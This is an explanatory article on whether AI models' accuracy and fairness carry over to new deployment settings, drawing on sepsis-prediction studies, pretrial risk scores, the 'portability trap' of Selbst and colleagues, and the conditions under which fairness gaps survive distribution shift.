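# Portability of AI models across deployment settings and the institutions they depend on

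## What it means for an AI model to be portable

An AI model is portable to the degree that a stated property, such as its accuracy, fairness or behaviour, holds outside the setting where that property was established. Portability matters because organisations often use models they did not build. A company may train a model on records from a few hospitals and sell it to several hundred others, which have different patients, record-keeping habits and ways of dividing work among staff. Medical statisticians, computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists all study what happens then, but they do not share a vocabulary, so much of the groundwork is settling what it means for a model to "work" somewhere else.

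Sepsis warning is a convenient example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to severe infection in which organs begin to fail. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* explains that prompt fluids and antibiotics are associated with lower mortality. Many American hospitals therefore run a model inside the electronic health record that scores every patient from 0 to 100 and warns staff when the score is high. The best-known model comes from Epic Systems, which sells health record software. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second version of its model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

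If a large university hospital and a small community hospital both switch this product on, what should be the same in both?

### Four things that may travel

At least four things might carry over when an AI model moves to a new setting: the method, the trained model, a claim about the model, and the outcome for patients. They are easy to confuse because one product name covers them all.

The method is a list of inputs, a type of model and a procedure for training it. The trained model is the fixed set of numbers produced by applying that method to a particular body of data, and it turns a patient's record into a score. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a regression formula with the same coefficients at every hospital. In the second version, hospitals share only the method. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis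 Definitions*, describe its use at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Epic specified the architecture, the inputs and the training settings. The local team then matched each input to its equivalent in their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 hospital visits. Another hospital that follows the same steps on its own records ends up with a different model under the same name.

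Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, distinguish the performance of one fixed model from the expected performance of a learning algorithm. If a clinic trains a model once, on data from 1990 to 2000, the gap between the training data and the clinic's current patients grows with each year of use. If the clinic instead retrains every year on the latest ten years of data, the gap stays constant. Asking whether the clinic's tool still works is therefore a question about a single model in the first case and about the retraining procedure in the second.

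Developers' claims about a trained model can fail in a new setting even if the model is unchanged. Suppose a formula with fixed coefficients catches 60 percent of the patients who develop sepsis at each of two hospitals and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who do not. (These two rates are invented.) In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the share of hospital visits with sepsis ranged from 2.2 to 7.1 percent. Among 10,000 visits at the higher rate, the formula would produce 426 correct alerts and 929 false ones, so nearly one alert in three would be correct. At the lower rate, it would produce 132 correct alerts and 978 false ones, or about one correct alert in eight. A claim that a third of alerts are correct would hold at the hospital where sepsis is more common but not at the one where it is less common. The claim that the formula catches 60 percent of cases would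 hold at both. A statement about portability therefore has to specify which property carries over.

Finally, a claim can hold in both places while patients fare differently. For example, a nurse at one hospital might reach the bedside within minutes of an alert, while nobody at the other is assigned to watch for alerts. In an extreme case at Mass General Brigham, the software computed and stored a score every 15 minutes during the evaluation by Dutta and colleagues. Clinicians never saw the scores, so even accurate ones could not change anyone's treatment.

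The same gap exists outside medicine. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, Chouldechova (2017) points out that some authorities use the scores to inform penalties and others use them to decide who should get help in staying out of trouble. Even if the tool's error rate is the same under both policies, a person it wrongly rates as high risk may get a harsher sentence under one and extra support under the other.

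### The setting and its institutions

A deployment setting is the place where people use a model, including its population, data systems, staff, routines and rules. Alpers and Westphal describe settings in medicine more formally. In their description, the prediction task, the model or algorithm, and the criteria for judging its performance stay fixed when a model moves. The patient population, the technical requirements (such as how complete the data must be) and the clinical context may differ between development and use. The clinical context includes the country, clinic, period, operating procedures and equipment.

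The things a model depends on include rules as well as equipment such as scanners. In everyday speech an institution is a hospital or a court, but social scientists often use the word for the rules that people there follow. Kudina and van de Poel (2024) use this sense in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, where institutions are social rules, formal like a statute or informal like a habit, that enable and constrain how people deal with one another. Their example is an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Two agencies could run the same software but have opposite rules on whether a civil servant may depart from its advice and whether a citizen can object, add evidence, or appeal to somebody independent.

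Some rules even determine what a model is supposed to predict. Sepsis has several official definitions, including one common in research and another used for hospital quality reporting in the United States. Dutta and colleagues applied both to the same 198,494 hospital visits and counted 5,832 cases under the research definition and 2,366 under the reporting one.

A sociotechnical system is a working arrangement of technology, people and institutions that together produce an outcome. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf trace the term to British coal mining after the Second World War. A mine owner had bought large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns offset the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute investigated. The miners had worked in small, stable teams, each responsible for its own tunnel and paid by the weight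 of coal it brought out. The new machines needed many men at once, and management now measured their output in bulk. This broke up the teams, and the miners lost the pride that went with them. The researchers concluded that they had to treat the machinery and the miners' social organisation as one unit, which they called a "socio-technical system".

### Shifts in the data and tests at new sites

When a model moves, the data it receives usually differ from the data developers used to build it. This difference is called distribution shift. The people may differ. In the study by Wong and colleagues, Black patients accounted for 5 percent of visits at Oregon Health & Science University and 66 percent at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The outcome may be rarer or more common, as in the example of the false alerts. The link between an input and the outcome may also change. If doctors in one hospital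 order a certain blood test only when they suspect sepsis, the presence of a result is a warning sign there, but not in a hospital that tests everybody. Shift can also happen without a move, as treatments and patients change over the years.

Distribution shift covers only some of the ways settings can differ. If a hospital reassigns its alerts from bedside nurses to a remote monitoring team, the setting has changed even though the incoming records look the same at first.

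The standard way to check a claim about a model elsewhere is external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from a place or period not used to build it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, insist that testers apply the model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting. The study by Wong and colleagues does not quite fit that definition, because each of the four health systems had first tuned Epic's second version on its own past patients. The study therefore tested a method for producing models more than it tested a single model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* distinguishes temporal validation, on later patients at the same location, from geographic validation, on patients somewhere else.

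A common measure in such tests is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two patients with sepsis scores of 40 and 15, and two patients without it scores of 20 and 5. There are four ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, and the model scores the patient with sepsis higher in three of them, so its AUROC is 0.75. Riley and colleagues caution that what counts as a high value depends on the field, and may be 0.8 where there are strong predictors but 0.6 where prediction is hard.

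The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. It does not measure calibration, which is whether a predicted risk of 30 percent corresponds to 30 sick patients in every hundred. It also does not show what score should trigger an alert. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at 14 at the University of Michigan and at 37 at Emory, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

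### Three measures of fairness

A claim that a model is fair may also hold in one setting and fail in another. Such claims take several mathematical forms, three of which recur throughout the literature. All three can be calculated from a table that sorts people by what the model predicted and what happened. The counts below are invented, with far more sepsis than a real ward would have, to keep the arithmetic simple.

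| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, flagged (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
| Sepsis, not flagged (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| No sepsis, flagged (false positives) | 10 | 16 |
| No sepsis, not flagged (true negatives) | 40 | 64 |
| All patients | 100 | 100 |

Write D = 1 if the model flags a patient, Y = 1 if the patient has sepsis, and G for the patient's group.

Demographic parity holds if the model flags each group at the same rate: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). Here it flags 50 of 100 patients in group A and 32 of 100 in group B, so demographic parity fails. Chouldechova and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) both call this measure statistical parity.

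*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds, which compares people whose true condition is the same. It requires P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for both y = 1 and y = 0. This means that both groups must have the same true positive rate (the share of sick patients whom the model flags, which doctors call sensitivity) and the same false positive rate (the share of healthy patients whom it flags). The table meets both conditions. The true positive rate is 80 percent in each group (40 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 20 in group B), and the false positive rate is 20 percent in each (10 out of 50 and 16 out of 80).

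Predictive parity requires that a flag be equally likely to be correct in both groups: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B). In group A, 40 of 50 flagged patients have sepsis (80 percent), compared with 16 of 32 in group B (50 percent), so predictive parity fails. A doctor who trusts the flag equally for both groups will be wrong much more often about flagged patients in group B.

### Neighbouring ideas

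Portability is easily confused with generalisation, which in machine learning usually means success on new data from the same source. Developers test for generalisation by withholding some of their records from training and scoring the model on them afterwards. A sepsis model that does well on withheld patients from Michigan has generalised in this sense, but the test doesn't show how well it would work in Atlanta. Riley and colleagues call performance in a similar population and setting "reproducibility", and performance in an intentionally different one "transportability". Machine-learning researchers draw much the same contrast between in-distribution and out-of-distribution generalisation.

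*Switching Contexts* (2021), a paper on language processing, measures a system's transportability as its performance on a task in a new domain, without retraining, relative to its performance on the same task in its original domain. Repeating this across many domains gives an average and a spread. The paper reserves "generalisability" for the wider case in which the task may also change.

Robustness to noise is narrower than portability. A robust sepsis model gives nearly the same score when a thermometer reads slightly high or a nurse mistypes a digit. Such errors occur within a single hospital, and a model that tolerates all of them could still fail in a hospital whose patients or testing habits differ. Programmers have long called software portable if it runs on different machines. Epic's first formula would be portable in that sense if two hospitals' servers returned the same score from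 the same inputs, even if the score predicted poorly at both hospitals.

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) uses "portability" in another sense, to mean whether a language model's choices in one decision problem are informative about its choices in another that has the same incentives but is presented differently.

### Why developers want reusable models

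Computer scientists have good reason to value components that work anywhere. Students learn early to treat a component as a black box, defined by its inputs and outputs, so that others can use it without knowing what is inside. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, which describes five "traps" in this way of thinking, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) observe that programmers regard transferable code as more useful, more skilful and even more beautiful. Machine learning suits this approach because practitioners sort problems by type of task. Predicting who will default on a loan and predicting who will reoffend are both classification tasks, and the same freely available software libraries work for both.

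Reuse also saves work, and in medicine it saves a lot. When a model performs poorly at a new site, statisticians usually update it with local data. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) notes that a model built to transport well from the start would need fewer updates and therefore fewer resources. People hope for even larger savings from foundation models, which developers train once on a broad body of data and then adapt to many tasks. *FoMoH* (2025), an evaluation of such models for health records, describes how a hospital could take a model trained at another hospital and use the model's summaries of patients directly, with no local training and lower computing costs.

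Small sites stand to gain most from portable models. Mass General Brigham could draw on a quarter of a million visits to train its sepsis model. Its two critical access hospitals, a category of small rural hospital in the United States, recorded 102 sepsis cases under the research definition in five and a half months of the study by Dutta and colleagues. A hospital of that size would have very few cases of its own to train a model on, so a ready-made model may be its only option.

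Researchers have pursued the same ambition for fairness. Selbst and colleagues describe work that treats a mathematical definition of fairness as a fixed module and builds it into the training of a classifier, and one well-regarded paper that offers a "fair wrapper" to put around any classifier. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) discusses free toolkits such as AIF360 and Fairlearn. These toolkits package measures of bias with algorithms for reducing it, which a developer can apply to a model for hiring, lending or bail.

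## The argument that fairness does not travel with a model

Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that software is only one part of such a system. They call describing the software as fair without looking at the rest of the system an "abstraction error". A ready-made fairness module depends on the assumption they reject, that fairness is a property of a model and stays with the model when it moves. Their argument draws on science and technology studies, a branch of social science that examines how people make and use technology.

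### Three frames

A frame is the boundary an analyst draws around what they study. Selbst and colleagues distinguish three frames, using the pretrial risk score as their running example. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return, release them on bail, or keep them in jail. In many places, the judge first sees a score estimating the risk that the defendant will miss a court hearing, and sometimes also the risk that they will commit a new crime before trial.

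In the algorithmic frame, the analyst takes the records as given and asks how well a model's outputs match the labels (here, whether past defendants appeared in court). Fairness cannot be defined in this frame, because the only goal is to capture the relation between inputs and labels. In the data frame, the analyst also examines the inputs and labels themselves, asking which groups the defendants belong to, whether the records are skewed, and whether errors fall more heavily on one group. Demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity belong to this frame, as did much of the technical work on fairness as of 2019.

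The sociotechnical frame also includes the people and institutions that act on the score. The outcome that matters to the defendant is the judge's decision on release, bail or detention. Selbst and colleagues write that once the frame includes these human decisions, an analyst can again study fairness as a property of the whole system.

### The framing trap

The paper describes five "traps", mistakes that designers make when they strip away context. Designers fall into the framing trap when they fail to model the entire system in which a standard such as fairness should hold. Suppose a vendor promises that if a court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will not exceed a stated percentage. Whether the promise holds depends on the judges, who may follow the score, ignore it, or depart from it more often for one group.

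In a hypothetical example, a tool recommends detention for 300 of 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, A and B, so its recommendations satisfy demographic parity. In one county, judges follow every recommendation and detain 300 people from each group. In the next county, judges also detain 10 percent of the 700 people in group A whom the tool would release and 20 percent of the 700 in group B, which brings the totals to 370 and 440. An audit of the tool alone would give the same result in both counties.

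Selbst and colleagues recommend what the sociologist John Law called "heterogeneous engineering", which means planning for the machines and the people together. They accept that nobody can include everything, but they think it would help to draw the boundary around the software and at least one social element, such as an institution or a regulation. It would also help if designers stated which parts of the system they examined, so that users know what the guarantee covers.

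### The portability trap

Designers fall into the portability trap when they fail to understand that a solution made for one social context can be misleading, inaccurate or harmful in another. Designers who avoid the framing trap can still fall into this one. Suppose they build a system for a particular court, include its judges, rules and routines in their analysis, and choose assumptions that are true there. If the system is fair, it is fair partly because it fits that court, which is no reason to expect it to fit another.

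Selbst and colleagues mention two such assumptions, from earlier work by two of them, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, with Carlos Scheidegger. The first is that the recorded data are close enough to the facts that matter. The second is that the groups are, on the whole, alike with respect to the task. If the records show a difference between groups, a designer who relies on the first assumption will treat it as real, while one who relies on the second will treat it as a sign that something went wrong in the recording. Either assumption could be right in a particular place.

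*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) also describes the portability trap as a consequence of the framing trap. Researchers draw a boundary around the system they study, then wrongly assume that the same boundary fits a new context. For example, developers who leave out the surrounding system may treat lending like pretrial detention, despite the differences between finance and criminal justice. Andrus and colleagues find the same danger in research on AI safety and on robots and vehicles that operate among people.

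Selbst and colleagues point out that even two court jurisdictions may have such different concerns about fairness that a system transfers badly between them. The relevant difference may lie outside the data. *Science and Technology Studies*, a teaching text on the five traps, gives the example of a chatbot tuned to give snarky replies, which people may find funny on a gaming platform but offensive on a loan application website.

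### Formalism, ripple effects and solutionism

The formalism trap is the belief that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of fairness. Selbst and colleagues object that legality often depends on the procedure behind a decision. It is illegal to dismiss someone because of their race, but it may be legal to dismiss the same person for another reason, even though the result is the same. People also disagree politically about what counts as discrimination, and legislatures and courts change the legal definition over time, so a designer who writes one definition into software takes a side in that dispute.

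The ripple effect trap concerns how a setting changes after a model arrives. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it. Defendants who suspect what a questionnaire is for may answer dishonestly, so their answers no longer resemble the ones the designer planned for. At sentencing, a score measures dangerousness, which bears on only one of at least seven recognised purposes of punishment, and judges may come to neglect the others, such as rehabilitation. After a local election, officials may keep people in jail with a tool that their predecessors adopted to reduce detention. Even a complete description of a new site can therefore go out of date once the model is running there.

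Solutionism is the failure to recognise that the best answer may involve no technology. A court that wants fewer people in jail could presume release for everyone charged with a nonviolent offence, and then it would not need to score them. Designers who start with a model never consider this option, so Selbst and colleagues put solutionism first when they turn the traps into a checklist.

### Scripts and French electrical equipment

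Selbst and colleagues borrow an idea from Madeleine Akrich, a French scholar who studied electrical equipment in Africa, to explain why a change of setting causes trouble. In *Comment décrire les objets techniques?*, Akrich (1987) points out that designers have to guess at the skills, motives and surroundings of future users, and that they build these guesses into the object. She calls the result a script, because it lays down roles for people to play. For instance, a two-handled hoe from Angola is made for women who carry a child on their backs.

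Her main case is a solar lighting kit. A French government agency wanted to bring lighting to developing countries and to help the French solar industry create a market. The kit had a panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. Its designers wanted it to work whatever its users did. They kept the wires to a fixed length because longer ones would waste power. They chose sealed batteries that needed no maintenance, and non-standard plugs so that nobody could tamper with the connections. For the same reason, they left out a separate switch.

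Each choice that made sense in France caused difficulty in Africa. People could not adapt the kit to rooms of different sizes, and shops outside the capitals did not stock the right lamps or batteries. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach. In a later English account, a chapter in *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, edited by Bijker and Law (1992), Akrich adds that the contractor forbade users to call a local electrician and promised to come by twice a year instead. Local electricians knew alternating current, but the kit ran on direct current, and a wrong connection could ruin it.

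Selbst and colleagues summarise the study by saying that French light bulbs and generators failed once imported to West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for electricity. This fits the lighting kit, but Akrich describes the generators as a success. In rural Senegal, public authorities gave small generators to village youth groups, who used them for plays and parties, lent them to members and rented them to other villagers. Whoever borrowed the machine bought the fuel. Because the fuel tank separated the cost of running the generator from the cost of owning it, lenders and borrowers had little to negotiate, and a metal frame made the machine easy to move. Akrich notes the apparent paradox that the kit, designed specifically for developing countries, left its users almost no freedom, while villagers built a complex organisation around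 a machine designed for other people and other climates.

Akrich's evidence supports a narrower lesson than the one in the 2019 paper. A script can fail outside the circumstances designers imagined, and designing for a specific place from far away does not prevent this. But a device with a loose script can work well in new places because local people make their own arrangements around it, and sometimes they rewrite a tight script too. In French Polynesia, a protective controller kept cutting off solar power while customers were watching television. The installer, tired of evening phone calls, added a fuse that let them restore the current until morning. In her chapter for Bijker and Law, Akrich expects a script to keep shaping how people understand a device as long as circumstances do not "diverge too radically" from the designer's predictions.

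However, a generator only has to be useful. A court can fit a risk score into its own routines, and that flexibility makes it harder for anyone outside the court to promise fair results.

### The argument in four premises

Selbst and colleagues do not number their premises, but their argument comes to this:

1. What has to be fair is the outcome, such as who goes to jail or who gets a job.
2. The outcome depends on the people and rules around the model.
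3. These differ between settings in ways that a shift in features and labels does not capture.
4. The right standard of fairness also depends on the setting.

It follows that nobody can simply assume that a guarantee of fairness established in one setting holds in another.

### What the fairness of a component reveals

Premise 1 is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of the formalism trap. If the law can treat two dismissals with the same result differently because of the employer's reasons, then the procedure has to be fair as well as the outcome. Adding procedure to the premise would not make fairness more portable, because hearings and rights of appeal depend on the local setting at least as much as outcomes do.

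A better reply in defense of fairness modules is that a component's fairness may still be informative about the outcome, though it is not proof. The teaching text *Science and Technology Studies* warns that a system made of components that each seem fair may itself be unfair. Suppose a firm hires only people who pass both a résumé screen and a skills test. Each alone would pass 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B. In group A the same 50 people pass both, so the firm hires 50. In group B only 25 people pass both, so it hires 25. Both components satisfy demographic parity, but the firm hires twice as many people from group A.

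With a single tool and a human decision-maker, the value of an audit depends on how people respond to the tool. Let D = 1 if the tool recommends detention, J = 1 if the judge detains the defendant, and G be the defendant's group. Then for each group g:

P(J = 1 | G = g) = a × P(D = 1 | G = g) + b × P(D = 0 | G = g)

Let a be the share of defendants whom judges detain when the tool recommends detention, and b the share they detain when it recommends release. If a and b are the same for both groups, the gap between the groups' detention rates equals (a − b) times the gap between their recommendation rates. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, a 10-point gap in detention recommendations becomes a 7-point gap in detentions, and equal recommendation rates produce equal detention rates. If judges ignore the tool, its fairness does not affect whom they detain, though a may still exceed b because the judges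 and the tool weigh some of the same facts. An audit of the tool is therefore good evidence about detentions where judges mostly follow its recommendations and respond to them in the same way for both groups, but the audit cannot show whether a particular court meets those conditions.

### Human decisions as variables

The equation also shows that analysts can treat human decisions as variables, which might seem to undermine premise 2. Selbst and colleagues partly concede this. They write that, in the best case, designers can start with the model and add more and more of the social context until they can make "useful claims about fairness".

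But a and b describe a court's judges, not the tool, so someone has to measure them at each new site and again if judges' habits change. Judges can also undermine a fairness guarantee without treating anyone differently because of their group. Suppose the tool that recommends detention for 300 people in each group does so at a score of 60 or above, but cautious judges detain everyone who scores 50 or above. If 50 people in group A and 150 in group B have scores in the fifties, the judges will detain 350 people from group A and 450 from group B. In the equation, b is now larger for group B, although every judge applied the same rule to all defendants. Selbst and colleagues warn that in this kind of case, a "shifted" threshold comes with a much poorer guarantee.

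They also think some settings are impossible to model, because the relevant facts can't be measured or the politics can't be predicted. Where information is lacking, they write, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better. They offer no data for that estimate, so it is better read as a reason for caution. They do recommend studying a tool's likely effects before a court adopts it.

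Premise 2 looks weakest where a model's output takes effect without human involvement, as when a lender's website rejects applicants automatically. Even then, the lender's rules affect how much harm a rejection does. The same rejection by the same model would do more harm at a lender that offers the applicant nothing else than at one that offers a different type of loan.

### Differences that the data do not show

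Premise 3 is aimed at domain adaptation, a family of methods for adjusting a model built on one dataset to work on another. These methods describe a setting by the joint distribution P(X, Y) of the features X and the labels Y. Selbst and colleagues grant that this description provides some portability but call it "not sufficiently expressive" to capture changes in social context.

They give no worked example, but arrest records can supply one. As Buyl and De Bie explain, developers who want to predict crime often have only arrests to learn from, and arrests depend on where the police patrol. Suppose two counties have exactly the same P(X, Y), where Y records whether a person was arrested again. In the first county, police patrol evenly and the arrests reflect actual offending. In the second, they concentrate on one neighbourhood and sometimes arrest innocent people there. A statistician who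 compared the two sets of records would find no distribution shift, and a model with equal error rates in the first county would show equal error rates in the second. Yet in the second county some of its apparently correct predictions would be false alarms, most of them about people in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood.

Sometimes a relationship that analysts take for granted depends on institutions that the new setting lacks. Akrich describes a case in Burkina Faso, where the government was planning electricity networks for towns. Its economists asked future customers at what price they would want a connection, assuming that price and demand are related everywhere. Its engineers instead mapped the legally registered plots and the houses solid enough to wire. According to the engineers, a network built to the economists' figures would have been absurdly small for the demand that appeared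 once the lines were up. Akrich argues that price and demand settle into a stable relationship only after electricity has become part of daily life.

A statistician can answer premise 3 by adding variables such as the intensity of patrols, the judges' decisions and the right to appeal. Each added variable turns a hidden difference between settings back into a difference in a distribution. This works in principle, so the premise holds for common methods but not for every possible one. In practice, someone has to know which variables to add and get data on them from the new site, often before anyone there has used the tool.

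Premise 3 also applies more to some pairs of settings than to others. Two courtrooms in one building may share their judges, jail, police force and rules of appeal. Selbst and colleagues say only that jurisdictions "may be different enough" to cause trouble, which allows that some are similar enough to avoid it.

### Whether the standard itself can travel

For premise 4, Selbst and colleagues compare hiring with detention. If a résumé screen wrongly passes an applicant, the employer wastes an interview, but if it wrongly rejects one, that person loses the chance at the job. In a criminal court, a false positive can keep a person who would have caused no harm in jail. People who care about fairness might therefore want to equalise one kind of error in hiring and another in detention.

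One objection is that some legal standards apply in many settings. The four-fifths rule, for example, is a guideline of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, which is below four-fifths and suggests a problem. The calculation works for any employer, and computer scientists have turned it into a general measure of bias called "disparate impact".

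In law, however, the calculation is only the first step in a disparate impact inquiry. The employer may show that the selection test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The other side may then show that an equally effective and less discriminatory test existed and that the employer refused to use it. These questions apply to every employer, but the answers depend on the employer, so two employers with the same 70 percent ratio can get different verdicts. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) describes the borrowing of the legal term as "epistemic trespassing", in which experts in one field make claims that belong to another.

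Some researchers have tried to build portable methods on the same pattern. Wielinga's *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness* draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that a community distributes different goods by different criteria, such as health care by need. In every setting, Wielinga would ask which goods an algorithm distributes, by what criteria people should receive them, and what part of social life the distributors and recipients represent. Wielinga's example is an algorithm that flags people on unemployment benefits for fraud inspections. If benefits should go to those in need, wrongly withholding them is a very serious harm, so Wielinga concludes that the false positive rate should be low overall and equal across groups. For a good distributed by another criterion, the same questions could lead to a different fairness measure.

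Wielinga acknowledges some large gaps in the method. Race and gender are not goods that anyone distributes, so the method does not centre on them, and a large, diverse society may not agree on what a good is for. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) also offers a procedure for choosing a fairness measure by context, expressly to mitigate the portability trap. It acknowledges that the procedure may be too prescriptive in some cases, and that taking a notion of fairness into another culture requires careful input from members of that culture. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests a more limited use for such methods. When a developer cites a fairness measure as evidence that a model is fair, an auditor can identify the moral assumptions in the measure. People at a new site could then decide whether they share those assumptions.

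These replies weaken premise 4 but do not refute it. The verdict on a model's fairness depends on the setting, but people in different settings may be able to reach their verdicts by the same method.

### How strong a conclusion follows

With these qualifications, the four premises support the modest conclusion. A fairness guarantee may still hold in a new setting, but someone who wants to call the model fair there needs evidence from that setting, or at least a good reason to think that it is like the original setting in the ways that matter.

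Selbst and colleagues go further, saying that a portable orientation "will almost always undo the very possibility of fairness", although fairness was the reason for wanting the code. Supporting "almost always" would take a count of how many tools were moved and how many of those were unfair in their new setting, which the paper doesn't provide. It relies instead on the theory of scripts, but the study that introduced that theory contains a counterexample, the Senegalese generators. A few sentences earlier, they also say that the outcome in a new context "may or may not be fair".

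A more charitable reading emphasises the word "orientation". If developers aim for portability and label their code "fair", other people may adopt it without checking how it works in their own setting. This claim about buyers' behaviour is plausible and testable. The evidence on fairness toolkits that Buyl and De Bie cite is mixed on this point. Practitioners found the toolkits hard to adapt to their own systems, which confirms that ready-made fairness does not transfer easily, but also means that these practitioners had noticed the mismatch.

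Selbst and colleagues also give the example of a mobile phone, which needs cell towers, regulators, standards bodies and contracts between companies, and stops working where there is no coverage or no roaming agreement. Yet most travellers' phones do work abroad, because companies and standards bodies have made the necessary conditions similar across countries. Courts could do something similar by adopting common rules on how judges use scores and how defendants contest them. A guarantee of fairness would then carry over more reliably, but some of the local argument about what fairness requires would be lost, and Selbst and colleagues regard that argument as part of the concept.

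### Later responses

Buyl and De Bie accept that fairness solutions are often not portable, but they doubt that AI alone is the cause. They write that many of the limits they survey are inherent in the ethical value of fairness in general. If so, the argument also applies to human procedures. A hiring policy or a training course for judges may work well in one place and badly in another, and a court that rejects an imported tool still has to make its decisions some other way. Buyl and De Bie conclude that technical methods remain valuable as part of broader solutions.

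*Abstracted Away* (2026) defends abstraction but criticises how researchers practise it. It distinguishes grounded abstraction, in which researchers deliberately choose what to leave out based on the context, from ungrounded abstraction, which removes details critical to the thing they are modelling. On this view, a portable model can be acceptable, but its developer must be able to explain why the omitted details do not matter for the purpose at hand.

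The critique has spread less among the engineers it addresses than among its sympathisers. According to *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025), most machine-learning researchers still treat sociotechnical thinking, including the five traps, as outside their field and rarely engage with it in depth. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review that compares software engineering with the human sciences, found 20 humanities articles making the same complaint, that AI practitioners often treat sociotechnical problems as technical and formal ones.

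One reason may be that the traps give engineers little practical guidance. Andrus and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the argument, say that knowing about the traps may make people more cautious but does not equip them to anticipate what will go wrong in a particular place. They propose that graduate students in AI learn as doctors and lawyers do in clinics, through long supervised work with the people a system will affect.

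Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026) argue in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* that existing accounts of such problems tend to blame either designers' limited social understanding or inherent technical constraints, which makes it hard to compare one setting with another. This criticism applies to the 2019 paper, which defines each of its traps as a failure to model, understand, account for or recognise something. Reinmund and colleagues instead list eleven kinds of mismatch between a tool and care workers' practices, arranged by where they occur along the path of care. They based the list on fieldwork, a review of long-term deployment studies, and workshops with practitioners in health care and social welfare.

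## Which fairness measures survive a change of population

Selbst and colleagues doubt that a distribution of features and labels can express a change of social context. Still, many differences between sites do appear in the data, and for some of them there are exact results, which depend on the fairness measure. For example, if a disease is rarer in one group at the new site, equalised odds can carry over while demographic parity and predictive parity fail.

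### Types of shift

S is the site, with S = 0 where developers built the model and S = 1 where somebody else uses it. X is a person's features, such as blood tests or a photograph. As before, G is the person's group (many papers write A), Y = 1 if the person has the condition, and D = 1 if the model flags them.

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) classifies shifts with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow from the site, S, to another variable means that the site affects that variable directly, not only through other variables.

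In a demographic shift, the arrow runs from S to G, so the mix of groups differs. One clinic may have older patients, for example. In a covariate shift, the arrow runs from S to X, so the features differ even between otherwise similar people. This can happen when one clinic photographs skin with a different camera. In a label shift, the arrow runs from S to Y. Among people of the same group, the disease may be more common at one clinic, or staff there may diagnose it by a different rule. A compound shift combines several of these. A new device might produce different images and attract younger and healthier patients.

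Label shift has two forms, and each preserves a different fairness measure. The form depends on whether Y causes the features or the features cause Y. In diagnosis, the disease causes the features, as when an infection causes a fever. A label shift then changes how common the disease is within each group, but sick people at the new site have the same kinds of features as sick people at the old one. When a model predicts a future event, the features often cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease. A label shift then means that people with identical features have different chances of the outcome at the two sites.

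### When a gap stays the same

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' flag rates, and the equalised odds gap is the difference between their error rates. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which a fixed model has the same gap at both sites. V denotes the model's inputs, either X alone or X and G together.

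The demographic parity gap is unchanged if V is independent of S given G:

P(V | G = g, S = 0) = P(V | G = g, S = 1) for every group g.

A fixed model always gives the same output for the same inputs. If the distribution of inputs within group A is the same at both sites, then so is the group's flag rate, the share of its members who score above the threshold. The same holds for group B, so the gap between the two flag rates is also the same at both sites.

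The equalised odds gap is unchanged if V is independent of S given Y and G:

P(V | Y = y, G = g, S = 0) = P(V | Y = y, G = g, S = 1) for every y and g.

The same reasoning applies, but separately to the sick and the healthy members of each group. If sick members of group A have the same inputs at both sites, the model catches the same share of them.

The conditions preserve gaps of any size, so a model with a 12-point gap at the first site would still have a 12-point gap at the second. They are sufficient but not necessary, because the gap can also stay the same when inputs change without moving anyone across the threshold, or when error rates change by the same amount in both groups.

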